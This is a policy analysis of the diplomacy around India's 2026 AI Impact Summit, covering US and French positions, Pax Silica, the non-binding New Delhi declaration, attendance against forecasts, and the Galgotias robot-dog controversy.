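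In August, officials questioned Meta for two days before moving on to technical talks about deepfakes, child sexual abuse material, bot accounts and unlabelled AI content. They asked for more human moderators, a better understanding of Indian languages and compliance with India's IT rules, according to Free Press Journal's *Govt-Meta Talks*. The New Indian Express' *Govt-Meta talks enter technical phase; Centre seeks action on deepfakes, CSAM* (2026) reported that Meta had to report the results and that officials would check its progress regularly. These demands were much more specific than anything published after the Davos meeting.

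In October, Vaishnaw promised that a consultation paper on AI regulation would be ready within a month. He called deepfakes a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society", according to The New Indian Express's *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).

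## How India and France presented the summit to Washington and other governments

While Vaishnaw was talking to companies in Davos, Indian diplomats were trying to win over governments, above all the American one. The United States distrusted global governance of AI and had refused to sign the statement of the Paris summit, which India and France co-chaired. France helped India make its case. The United States sent a delegation to New Delhi and endorsed the declaration, but the delegation came mainly to promote American technology. By November, India had also joined a small US-led group for protecting AI supply chains.

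### Why Washington mattered

In Paris, Vice President J. D. Vance had warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry and said American AI must stay free of ideological bias, as Hallam reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). Modi had spoken moments earlier and asked for "collective, global efforts to establish governance and standards". China signed the Paris statement, but the United States did not. If the United States had refused again in New Delhi, India would have had a text supported by China but not by the country where most frontier AI companies are based.

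Relations were also bad for reasons unrelated to AI. In January 2026, Indian goods faced a 25 per cent US tariff and a further 25 per cent levy because India was buying Russian oil. President Donald Trump announced in early February that he would cut the tariff to 18 per cent and drop the levy, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026).

American supporters of the summit argued that the United States also had something to lose. Omaar and Kertai (2026), in *Event Recap*, wrote that India was positioning itself as a bridge to the Global South, and that other developing countries would judge from the summit what kind of AI partner the United States meant to be.

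### The January events in Washington

The Indian embassy took part in a series of meetings with American think tanks. On 16 January, its deputy head, Namgya Khampa, presented India's priorities at a panel with two research organisations and the Senate AI Caucus, a group of senators interested in AI, according to LatestLY (2026).

Four days later, the Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank ITIF, and The Dialogue, an Indian think tank, held an official pre-summit event on AI adoption, compute and governance. Google paid for the event and, according to ORF America's *Presentation* (2026), hosted it at Google's government affairs office. The programme in ITIF's *Advancing Multilateral AI Partnerships* (2026) lists three Google speakers and keynotes by an Indian diplomat and a US State Department official. ITIF promised that the event would "feed directly into" the summit's agenda,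 but the government's day-by-day agenda dated from four days earlier.

Google's influence was clearest on computing power. Behnaz Kibria of Google Cloud argued that fair access meant having data centres inside the country, such as the one Google planned in Visakhapatnam, so that developers could keep sensitive data there. Jeffrey Bean of ORF America, a think tank, suggested older, recertified GPUs, which would be cheaper and good enough to run most applications in India, even if American laboratories needed the newest ones for research. Han Sheng Chia of the Center for Global Development doubted that models were the main obstacle, saying that people in many places lacked a way to use them over a slow connection, such as by voice or text message.

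The Stimson Center held an event on open-source AI on 27 January with support from MeitY and the Indian embassy. Sunayna Dabas of the embassy repeated Vaishnaw's three aims from Davos almost word for word. She also said that more than 25 heads of state or government would come to New Delhi, along with a "very-high power" US delegation whose members she knew but could not name, according to the Stimson Center's *TRANSCRIPT* (2026). The embassy had therefore secured American attendance before the best-known of the January events.

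Anand Raghuraman of Mastercard argued that AI cooperation had survived the tariff dispute because a US–India technology programme called TRUST gave officials and companies a separate channel, which kept working while trade talks went badly. He said the programme also gave company boards confidence that large investments in India were politically safe. But he listed remaining risks, including US export controls on chips, India's unease about depending on foreign infrastructure, and the rise of competing technology blocs such as Pax Silica, a US-led group that India had not yet joined.

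### What France had at stake

France and India had been working together on AI policy since before the Paris summit. Officials and researchers from both countries met in Bengaluru in January 2025 and again in Paris that February, according to *India-France AI Policy Roundtable*, from India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser. The two governments then issued a joint declaration on AI, agreed to place ten Indian start-ups in the Paris incubator Station F, and planned a joint centre for digital sciences. They had also named 2026 their "Year of Innovation". France was a partner in the summit's resilience group, and India had joined the coalition on sustainable AI that France launched in Paris, so a successful summit in New Delhi would keep French projects going.

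India and France also shared an interest in Africa. On 28 January, the French development agency, AFD, hosted an India–Africa–France meeting at its Paris headquarters. According to AFD's *Building Bridges through AI* (2026), the meeting was meant to support the summit's economic growth group and show working uses of AI in development. One panel was to discuss small, efficient models and shared data centres for places with limited power. AFD's chief economist was to present an index of how ready countries are for AI investment.

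France was also preparing its own summit with African countries in Nairobi, with AI as a main theme, and the meeting's programme reflected this. Only four of the 27 people listed came from the Indian government or Indian organisations, and one of those four was unconfirmed. The meeting probably helped French relations with Africa more than it helped the working group, which had met in Lucknow two weeks earlier and had to present its results three weeks later.

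### The two ambassadors at CSIS

The think tank CSIS organised the 30 January conference in Washington as an official pre-summit event, with funding from Fathom, an American non-profit that works on AI policy. Fathom's Shana Mansbach spoke on the governance panel with Russ Headlee of the State Department, according to CSIS's *Exploring Global AI Policy Priorities Ahead of the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The first panel, "Reflections on Paris and Prospects for New Delhi", featured the two host countries' ambassadors to the United States, Vinay Kwatra of India and Laurent Bili of France. Gregory Allen, who had interviewed Krishnan in December, moderated.

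Kwatra based his case on the number of people AI could reach in India. He described the summit as an effort to "democratize AI", meaning to make it easy for people to get, adapt and spread. He argued that governments should move towards results and not confine themselves to regulation. He considered India a good place to start because Indians take up new technology readily. The Aadhaar identity scheme and UPI had become available to 1.4 billion people at almost no cost to them, and he expected AI applications developed in India to spread to other countries in the same way. The full conversation is in The AI Policy Podcast's *The Indian and French Ambassadors to the US on Global AI Summits* (2026).

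This was a good pitch for Washington because it offered American companies a vast market and included little about rules. It also changed the meaning of Planet, one of the summit's three principles. The official background note defined Planet mainly in environmental terms, but Kwatra explained it as the idea that technology should not be "centered just on a particular geography", and mentioned the environment only in a remark about using resources frugally.

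Bili defended the record of the Paris summit. He said its first goal had been to change the global conversation, so that governments would be less defensive about safety and think more about the benefits for work, culture, health and the environment. He also named concrete results, including Current AI, the coalition on sustainable AI and the International AI Safety Report, although that last project began at Bletchley Park. Above all, he said, the summit had been a "very powerful catalyst" for investment, with private pledges of about €109 billion for France.

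The two men agreed that the next step was to put existing ideas into practice and to involve more countries. Bili said that President Macron would bring ministers, researchers and companies to New Delhi, and that France would help run side events on sustainable and public-interest AI. The Morung Express' *India, France frame AI Impact Summit as global south milestone* (2026) reported that both also wanted to prevent a patchwork of different AI rules. In the transcript, however, Bili raises this danger, while Kwatra speaks of balancing innovation and safety. The difference makes sense because French companies already have to follow the EU's AI Act and would gain if other countries had similar rules, whereas India had no such law for others to adopt.

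Allen was friendly but asked some awkward questions. When he asked where Paris had fallen short, Bili admitted that the technology was moving so fast that governments risked falling behind. Kwatra would not name any of the chief executives he expected.

Allen then asked why companies should build data centres in India when they could serve Indians over the internet from the United States, France or the Gulf. Kwatra said he found the technical side difficult to define, but pointed to India's energy supply and the advantages of developing AI where people use it. Allen himself offered a better argument, that access to electricity limits how quickly companies can add computing power and India had been adding generating capacity faster than many countries.

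He also brought up the trade agreement India and the EU had just announced after 18 years of talks. Kwatra assumed it would help trade in AI but had not seen the details. One of the ambassadors pointed at Allen, the American, and said "thanks to you", apparently meaning that US trade policy had pushed India and Europe together.

Kwatra did not say what the leaders' declaration would contain, including whether it would mention governance. He described India's approach as "pragmatic and balanced" and avoided the word "regulation", preferring "governance". His caution probably suited the Americans better than the remarks of Ajay Sood, the Indian government's scientific adviser, who addressed the same conference from India. Sood said the summit put strong emphasis on global governance, guidelines and standards, according to Jayaraman (2026), in *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 to Focus on "People,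 Planet, and Progress"*.

### How other governments responded

Representatives of more than 100 countries attended at India's invitation. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* lists among them the leaders of Brazil, France, Spain, Bolivia, Mauritius and Sri Lanka, and says the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, also came.

Several governments had other business in New Delhi. Macron visited when India was close to approving the purchase of up to 114 French fighter jets, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *India's Global AI Summit Taps into Ambition, Anxiety*. Canada sent its AI minister, Evan Solomon, shortly before a planned visit by its prime minister. Attendance therefore reflects India's importance as a partner more than support for its ideas about AI.

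China endorsed the declaration, but one participant said that Chinese participation at the event was "almost none". It is unclear how senior a delegation India had hoped for.

### The American message in New Delhi

Vance did not return, and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the US delegation. It also included Sergio Gor, the ambassador to India, and senior officials from the State and Commerce Departments. Kratsios spoke on 20 February, before the leaders' declaration came out, according to New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*.

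Michael Kratsios called the summits' move from safety to action and then impact "clearly a positive development", but suspected that it was largely cosmetic (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios, 2026). He said international forums such as the UN's dialogue on AI governance still had "a general atmosphere of fear". He argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He wanted national rules written for particular uses and sectors, and said the public needed safeguards in order to trust AI.

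Kratsios agreed with his hosts that developing countries were falling behind, and he named two reasons, a lack of money and a lack of technical skill. His remedy was to import American technology. Real sovereignty, in his account, meant owning and using the best systems available while a country's own companies developed theirs, since no country could build everything itself. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the help on offer:

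- a programme to include partner countries' leading AI companies in American export packages;
- a Tech Corps within the Peace Corps, whose volunteers would help put AI into public services;
- a new fund at the World Bank and loans from several US agencies;
- work on common standards for AI agents.

The American offer was more concrete for a poor country than the summit's charter on access, which came with no money, but much of the help was tied to buying American products. Kratsios promised that buyers would own what American companies built for them ("They build it; it's yours") and denied wanting to lock them in. However, owning a data centre does not guarantee access to new chips or the next version of a model, a problem India soon raised with Washington.

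The United States then endorsed the declaration, though it had not signed the one in Paris. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) takes this as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. That is plausible, but the endorsement is poor evidence of a change of mind because the declaration's wording is weak and, according to MeriTalk, even Iran and Russia signed it.

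### India joins Pax Silica

On 20 February, the day Kratsios rejected global governance, India joined a smaller arrangement, Pax Silica, at the summit. Vaishnaw and Gor were present. The United States had launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on, and to rely less on China. India was not in the initial group, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*.

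India and the United States also agreed an AI partnership. In their joint statement, they promised to move "beyond the paralysis of fear" and called failing to lead in AI a greater risk to democracies than the technology's rapid advance, according to NDTV. The statement is much closer to Vance's speech in Paris than to India's own guidelines, which had discussed loss of control and biased decisions in some detail. Raja Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, thought the two agreements helped renew technology ties after a turbulent 2025. The tariff deal of the same month suggests that India was mending the whole relationship, including its ties on AI.

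Joining a group designed to reduce dependence on Chinese industry also made India's claim to independence harder to sustain, though India could still trade and talk with China. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute had praised India as the country that most confidently refused to treat AI as a race between the United States and China, according to NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*.

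In return, India wanted reliable access to American AI. Krishnan's ministry raised the matter in June 2026, during a Pax Silica summit in Washington. Indian officials feared that a sudden export restriction could cut off models that public services depended on. Krishnan said afterwards that the Americans had mentioned an understanding that access, once given, would continue. "I think that was an assurance," he added (Patel, 2026, *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance*).

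By then Pax Silica had grown to 24 countries, plus the EU and Taiwan. Jeffrey Bean, who had spoken at Google's office in January, defends it in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* (Bean) but notes complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. The New Delhi declaration is also non-binding.

On 15 November, India and nine other members signed a more specific text, the San Francisco Declaration. It refers to "Super Intelligence" supply chains because Trump had ordered the US government to use that name for AI, according to The Indian Awaaz's *India, U.S. and other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026). The ten governments agreed to protect infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications, as well as sensitive technology, including materials, software and manufacturing knowledge that a hostile government could use for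 military or economic advantage. They also called for stronger enforcement of national controls and proposed five working groups, including one on using AI in important industries, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

The new text is largely about keeping sensitive resources out of the wrong hands, which is in tension with the summit's charter on access. A government can still follow both if it shares openly published models and guards advanced chipmaking. But the other signatories are the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. No African or Latin American country has signed, and neither has France.

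## What the preparations produced in February 2026 and afterwards

By March 2026, 90 countries, including the United States and China, had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but it committed them to almost nothing. Attendance at the AI Impact Summit exceeded most forecasts, and the organisers were not ready for the crowds.

### Attendance against the forecasts

Vaishnaw gave the first detailed forecast at a briefing on 30 January. According to Daily Excelsior's *Vaishnaw promises 'larger scale' second-version of India AI Mission up ahead*, 15 heads of state or government, over 40 ministers, and more than 100 chief executives and other senior executives had confirmed. On 8 February, the Press Information Bureau expected 15–20 heads of government, over 50 ministers and more than 40 chief executives. The figure for company leaders is probably lower because the January count included executives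 below chief executive.

The table compares these forecasts with the figures reported afterwards. The January figures for visitors and exhibitors come from the press office's briefings of 20 and 21 January. The early February figure for participants comes from News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit registers over 35000 participants*. A dash means no forecast is available.

| | January forecast | Early February forecast | Reported afterwards | Who counted |
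|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of state or government | 15 | 15–20 | 20, later 22 | Foreign ministry, then MeitY |
| Ministers | Over 40 | Over 50 | 45 ministerial delegations | Foreign ministry |
| Company leaders | Over 100 | Over 40 | Over 100 | DGA Group |
| Countries | — | Over 100 | 100, later "more than 100" | Foreign ministry, then MeitY |
| Visitors | Over 150,000 | Over 300,000 participants in seven main events | About 600,000 | MeitY |
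| Exhibitors | 300–400 | — | Over 900 | MeitY |

The foreign ministry's spokesman, Randhir Jaiswal, gave his figures at a press conference on 20 February, and the transcript is in Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Jitin Prasada, Vaishnaw's deputy, gave MeitY's figures in a written reply to parliament, according to Rediff's *Galgotias University Removed from AI Expo* (2026).

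The figure for company leaders is the least well supported. DGA Group's totals of 60 ministers and over 100 executives closely match a forecast that PM India published before the leaders met, so the consultancy may have repeated the forecast instead of counting who came.

The visitor total is also uncertain. Vaishnaw told reporters on 20 February that the organisers had recorded more than 500,000 visitors and that the real number was probably about 600,000. Parliament received the higher figure in March. The news agency AFP reported "tens of thousands" of people, perhaps counting only the conference, while DGA Group reports 300,000 registered delegates. The exhibition was free and ran for six days, so the official total may count repeat visitors more than once. Half the official total would still be twice the January forecast.

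Vaishnaw had also promised on 30 January that Indian IT companies would launch more than 200 AI models for particular industries, according to News On AIR (2026). At his closing press conference he counted the three government-backed models launched so far, but gave no total for the industry models.

The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that the government had spent 650 million rupees (about $7 million) on the summit by 9 March. That is about 1,100 rupees, or $12, for each of the 600,000 visitors. Prasada told members of parliament that the government had not designed the summit to estimate economic growth or new jobs. This is fair for a conference, but in January the press office had promised that the summit would emphasize measurable social and economic outcomes.

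### How governments negotiated the declaration

In late December, India hoped for a consensus declaration that would emphasise inclusion and wider access to AI resources, according to The Week's *PM to inaugurate expo opening ceremony of India AI Impact Summit* (2025). The Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) shows that by 15 January the European Commission was preparing to discuss a text on the EU's behalf. National officials were to consider the plan on 22 January.

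Governments had a "revised" draft by 10 February, published in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Three days later, the Council circulated the text that the Commission was to endorse. The final declaration differs from both only in the list of countries and in small corrections of grammar and spelling. Governments had therefore settled the wording at least nine days before their leaders met on 19 February, as is normal for a summit, and nothing said in New Delhi changed it.

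DGA Group reports that governments softened parts of the declaration under outside pressure. Its examples are the new name for the AI Safety Commons and the absence of the word "inclusivity", which was central to Modi's speech. Both changes must have come before 10 February, because the draft from that date already matches the final text on these points.

Two of the seven themes were also renamed. "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" became "Access for Social Empowerment", and "Safe and Trusted AI" became "Secure and Trusted AI". DGA Group does not say who asked for the changes. The United States is the most likely candidate, since it had refused to sign a Paris statement with "inclusive" in its title. The EU endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support for some of the working groups' projects because it thought they duplicated the UN's work.

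In March, Prasada told parliament that the declaration's endorsers had affirmed their commitment to "trusted, inclusive, democratic, and human-centric AI norms", though the words "inclusive" and "human-centric" do not appear in the declaration.

### What the governments agreed to

The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, is under 1,000 words and has a section on each of the seven themes. It names ten outputs from the working groups, but its verbs commit governments to little.

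| Wording | What it applies to | What it asks of governments |
|---|---|---|
| "take note of" | The access charter, the Global AI Impact Commons, the science network, the inclusion platform, the reskilling principles and two playbooks | Nothing, since they only acknowledge that these exist |
| "recognize" | The Trusted AI Commons, its guidance note and the principles on efficient AI | Mild approval |
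| "underscore the importance of" | Energy-efficient AI | A shared opinion |
| "will work to foster" | A shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity | Some effort, with no way to measure it |
| "remain committed to" | "Our shared aspirations" | Continued goodwill |

The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration, and "governance" does not occur at all. Governments set no deadlines, promised no money and gave nobody the job of checking progress. On 20 February, a reporter asked Vaishnaw how he would ensure that the declaration and the companies' promises were carried out. He pointed to the memorandums of understanding (MOUs) signed that week, which he called "real MOUs, real understanding". MOUs are usually non-binding agreements to cooperate. These may lead to useful projects, but they do not oblige any government to carry out the declaration.

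### What survived of the January aim of accessibility

The paragraph on democratizing AI resources is the easiest to compare with the three aims Vaishnaw set out at Davos. In January, he had stressed benefits for the Global South and a shared system modelled on UPI, and the press office had promised access that was "equitable and affordable for all".

In the declaration, the leaders still recognised the importance of "enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources" so that all countries could develop and use AI. But the declaration dropped the word "equitable" and any mention of the Global South. It also does not mention compute, datasets or a shared system like UPI.

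The paragraph opens by calling robust digital infrastructure and affordable connectivity "prerequisites" for using AI, a condition that was not among Vaishnaw's aims. The condition is true, since a cloud service is useless in a village with no internet, but it shifts attention from what rich countries might share to what poor countries still have to build. India's original question about how to pool AI infrastructure became a general statement that access is important.

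Impact was somewhat better represented than accessibility, because the section on economic growth supports copying successful projects from one country to another. Safety was covered mainly as a matter of security.

### How 70 endorsements became 92

The organisers published the declaration on 21 February, a day later than expected. eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026) quotes Vaishnaw as saying there was "huge consensus" and that India was only trying to increase the number of signatories. The declaration had more than 70, and he hoped to pass 80, compared with about 60 in Paris. He told reporters it was natural to want a record for a summit of this size, and added that Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission would have to keep working on the signatures.

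The number of names on the New Delhi Declaration kept rising after its publication. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) gave 86 countries on the day of release. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 names: 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. The foreign ministry's list now has 92, adding Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala to the embassy's list.

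The final total of 92 includes the EU and the agricultural fund, so the number of countries is 90. One essay in the Carnegie India collection introduced by Singh counts the two bodies twice, giving 92 countries plus the EU and the fund.

The list of endorsing countries includes the United States, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine, which rarely endorse the same text. All 27 EU members are on the list and make up almost a third of it. India had presented the summit as the Global South's own, but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries are on the list, and Nigeria and South Africa are both missing. The missing governments did not necessarily refuse, since they may not have sent anyone or may have needed more time.

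### Crowds and closed doors

The crowds resulted partly from the organisers' decision to make entry free and not limit registrations. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, said they "never anticipated that there would be so many people", according to a news report republished by LexisNexis. Visitors complained of overcrowding and long queues for food. Some outlets ran out of ingredients, and some vendors reportedly refused digital payments, even though the summit presented UPI as a model for the world.

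Krishnan's explanation is only partly convincing. Although only 35,000 people had registered by early February, the ministry was already expecting more than 300,000 participants. If 600,000 people came over the five days the exhibition was open to the public, average attendance was 120,000 a day in a space of about 70,000 square metres. The organisers could have issued free tickets for particular days or times.

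Security made the crowding worse. Modi opened the exhibition on 16 February, and Bloomberg reported the next day that a lockdown before his visit had left delegates stranded without food or water. Dhananjay Yadav, an entrepreneur from Bengaluru, said that someone had stolen his company's wearable devices from its stand inside the high-security zone. Police later recovered them. Other exhibitors complained of thefts, and the organisers said they had returned the missing items. These problems stemmed from the decision to hold a public fair and a prime minister's visit in the same halls on the same day.

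On 19 February, the organisers closed the venue to the public for Modi's next visit, which angered people who had registered for that day. This was the easiest failure to avoid, because the agenda published in January put the opening ceremony and the leaders' meeting on the 19th, giving the organisers a month to stop taking public registrations for that date. The extra exhibition day on 21 February gave some people another chance but was little use to those who had already travelled home.

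On 20 February, police detained people who had staged a shirtless protest against Modi inside the venue despite tight security. The protesters said they were from the youth wing of the opposition Congress party, and they objected in part to India's recent trade deal with the United States. Vaishnaw accused Congress of trying to disrupt the summit and said that young people had rejected its "negative politics".

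### The robot dog

The exhibition's best-known failure involved a robot dog. *India's AI embarrassment when robot dog made in China put on display* (Roy, 2026) reports that a professor from the private Galgotias University showed the robot to the state broadcaster DD News on 17 February. She called it Orion and said the university's Centre of Excellence had developed it. Internet users soon identified it as the Go2, which the Chinese company Unitree sells for $1,600 and up.

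The university first complained of a "propaganda campaign". The next day it apologised, saying that the professor did not know where the robot came from and had no permission to speak to the media. She denied having clearly claimed that the university had created it. By then the organisers had ordered the university to leave. Its staff packed up amid reports that the stand's electricity had been cut off, according to Alt News' *Galgotias fiasco* (2026).

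Like the organisers, DD News and the IT minister, Vaishnaw, failed to check the claim. DD News broadcast it, and Vaishnaw shared pictures of the robot in a post praising India's "sovereign models", then later deleted the post. He had spent weeks telling foreign companies that India could build its own AI, so he had a strong reason to want the claim to be true.

According to Outlook India's *Misinformation Can't Be Encouraged* (2026), Krishnan responded that exhibitors should show only "genuine and actual work" and that "misinformation cannot be encouraged". He also stressed the need for a code of conduct. The rule is sensible, but enforcing it depended on strangers recognising a popular product. An exhibitor could apparently present a shop-bought robot as an invention, even though applicants for the AI for ALL prize had to pass two rounds of judging.

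More than 900 exhibitors came, at least twice as many as the press office had forecast, so the organisers could not have tested every product. A university may properly display a Chinese robot that it uses for teaching, but the organisers could have avoided most of the trouble by requiring each product to be labelled with its maker's name.

Vaishnaw said the organisers had taken immediate action against anyone who demeaned the work of Indian engineers and start-ups. Asked what he had learned from the summit, he said he was surprised at "how one small thing can be highlighted so much". He did not name the robot, but he probably meant it. One mislabelled exhibit among hundreds does not discredit the rest. The robot attracted so much attention because the summit was supposed to show that India could build such things itself.

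### Trade fair or governance meeting

Critics argued that the exhibition and business deals had crowded out the summit's original purpose. TIME noted that the series began as a way for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI. A writer in Tech Policy Press argued on 19 February that India, like France before it, treated the summit mainly as a trade event, and predicted that its declaration would lead to little real governance. AFP reported after the declaration's publication that critics found it too generic to protect the public.

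Officials readily discussed the exhibition's size and the more than $250 billion in investment pledges, but Vaishnaw would not describe the contents of a declaration that governments had already settled. He also celebrated a Guinness World Record for 250,000 pledges to use AI responsibly, which measures publicity more than safety. DGA Group found no concrete progress on international standards or tests apart from the Trusted AI Commons, and concluded that the New Delhi summit had not advanced even a minimal framework for global governance.

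The exhibition did not cause the weak declaration, because negotiators had finished their work before it opened and a smaller event would have faced the same American opposition to global rules. A large public fair also suited a summit about getting people to use AI. Brookings saw the summit as a shift from safety towards the spread of AI and its effects on development. In New Delhi a student or shopkeeper could walk in free and try the products, whereas the Bletchley Park summit was a closed meeting of a small group of officials and executives.

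India can fairly claim to have kept the United States, China and Europe in the same process after the split in Paris. Singh also argues that later hosts will find it hard to abandon India's emphasis on developing countries. These are real diplomatic achievements in who takes part and what they discuss, but the summit produced almost no new rules.

### The UN dialogue and the Geneva summit

The United Nations took up some of the work that the summit left undone. The summit included a consultation for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all member states. The General Assembly had scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. At the summit, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "less hype, less fear" and more evidence, and announced that the Assembly had confirmed the 40 members of a new scientific panel on AI. The UN modelled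 the panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews research for governments.

The UN dialogue could deal with subjects that the New Delhi declaration avoided. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and agreements on access to AI, reliable information and government use of AI. The proposal on access overlaps with India's charter, which helps explain the EU's worry about duplication. The UN has a permanent staff and a wider membership than the summits, but it has to get more governments to agree, and the US government had already dismissed the dialogue.

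DGA Group also expected many safety researchers to put more effort into the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, led by Stuart Russell. The association was due to meet in Paris just after the summit with at least 1,000 participants. Its board includes the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. Chinese researchers and companies had been largely absent from New Delhi, so a separate forum could include people the summit had missed.

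Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is due to follow. In the Carnegie India collection, Tejas Bharadwaj suggests that the Swiss could seek agreement on what "secure" and "trustworthy" AI means in practice. They could also start talks on an international institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to test AI models independently. He sees little interest among the leading AI countries in a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency. A shared laboratory is more realistic because it could help countries that cannot afford their own tests without giving anyone the power to ban a model. But it would need money and access to the companies' models, and governments promised neither in New Delhi.

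The 13 companies behind the frontier AI commitments promised to publish their usage statistics by the Geneva summit, one of the few promises made in New Delhi with a deadline. The governments set no deadline for themselves, so the Swiss hosts will have to decide whether to ask them to report what they have done since February 2026.
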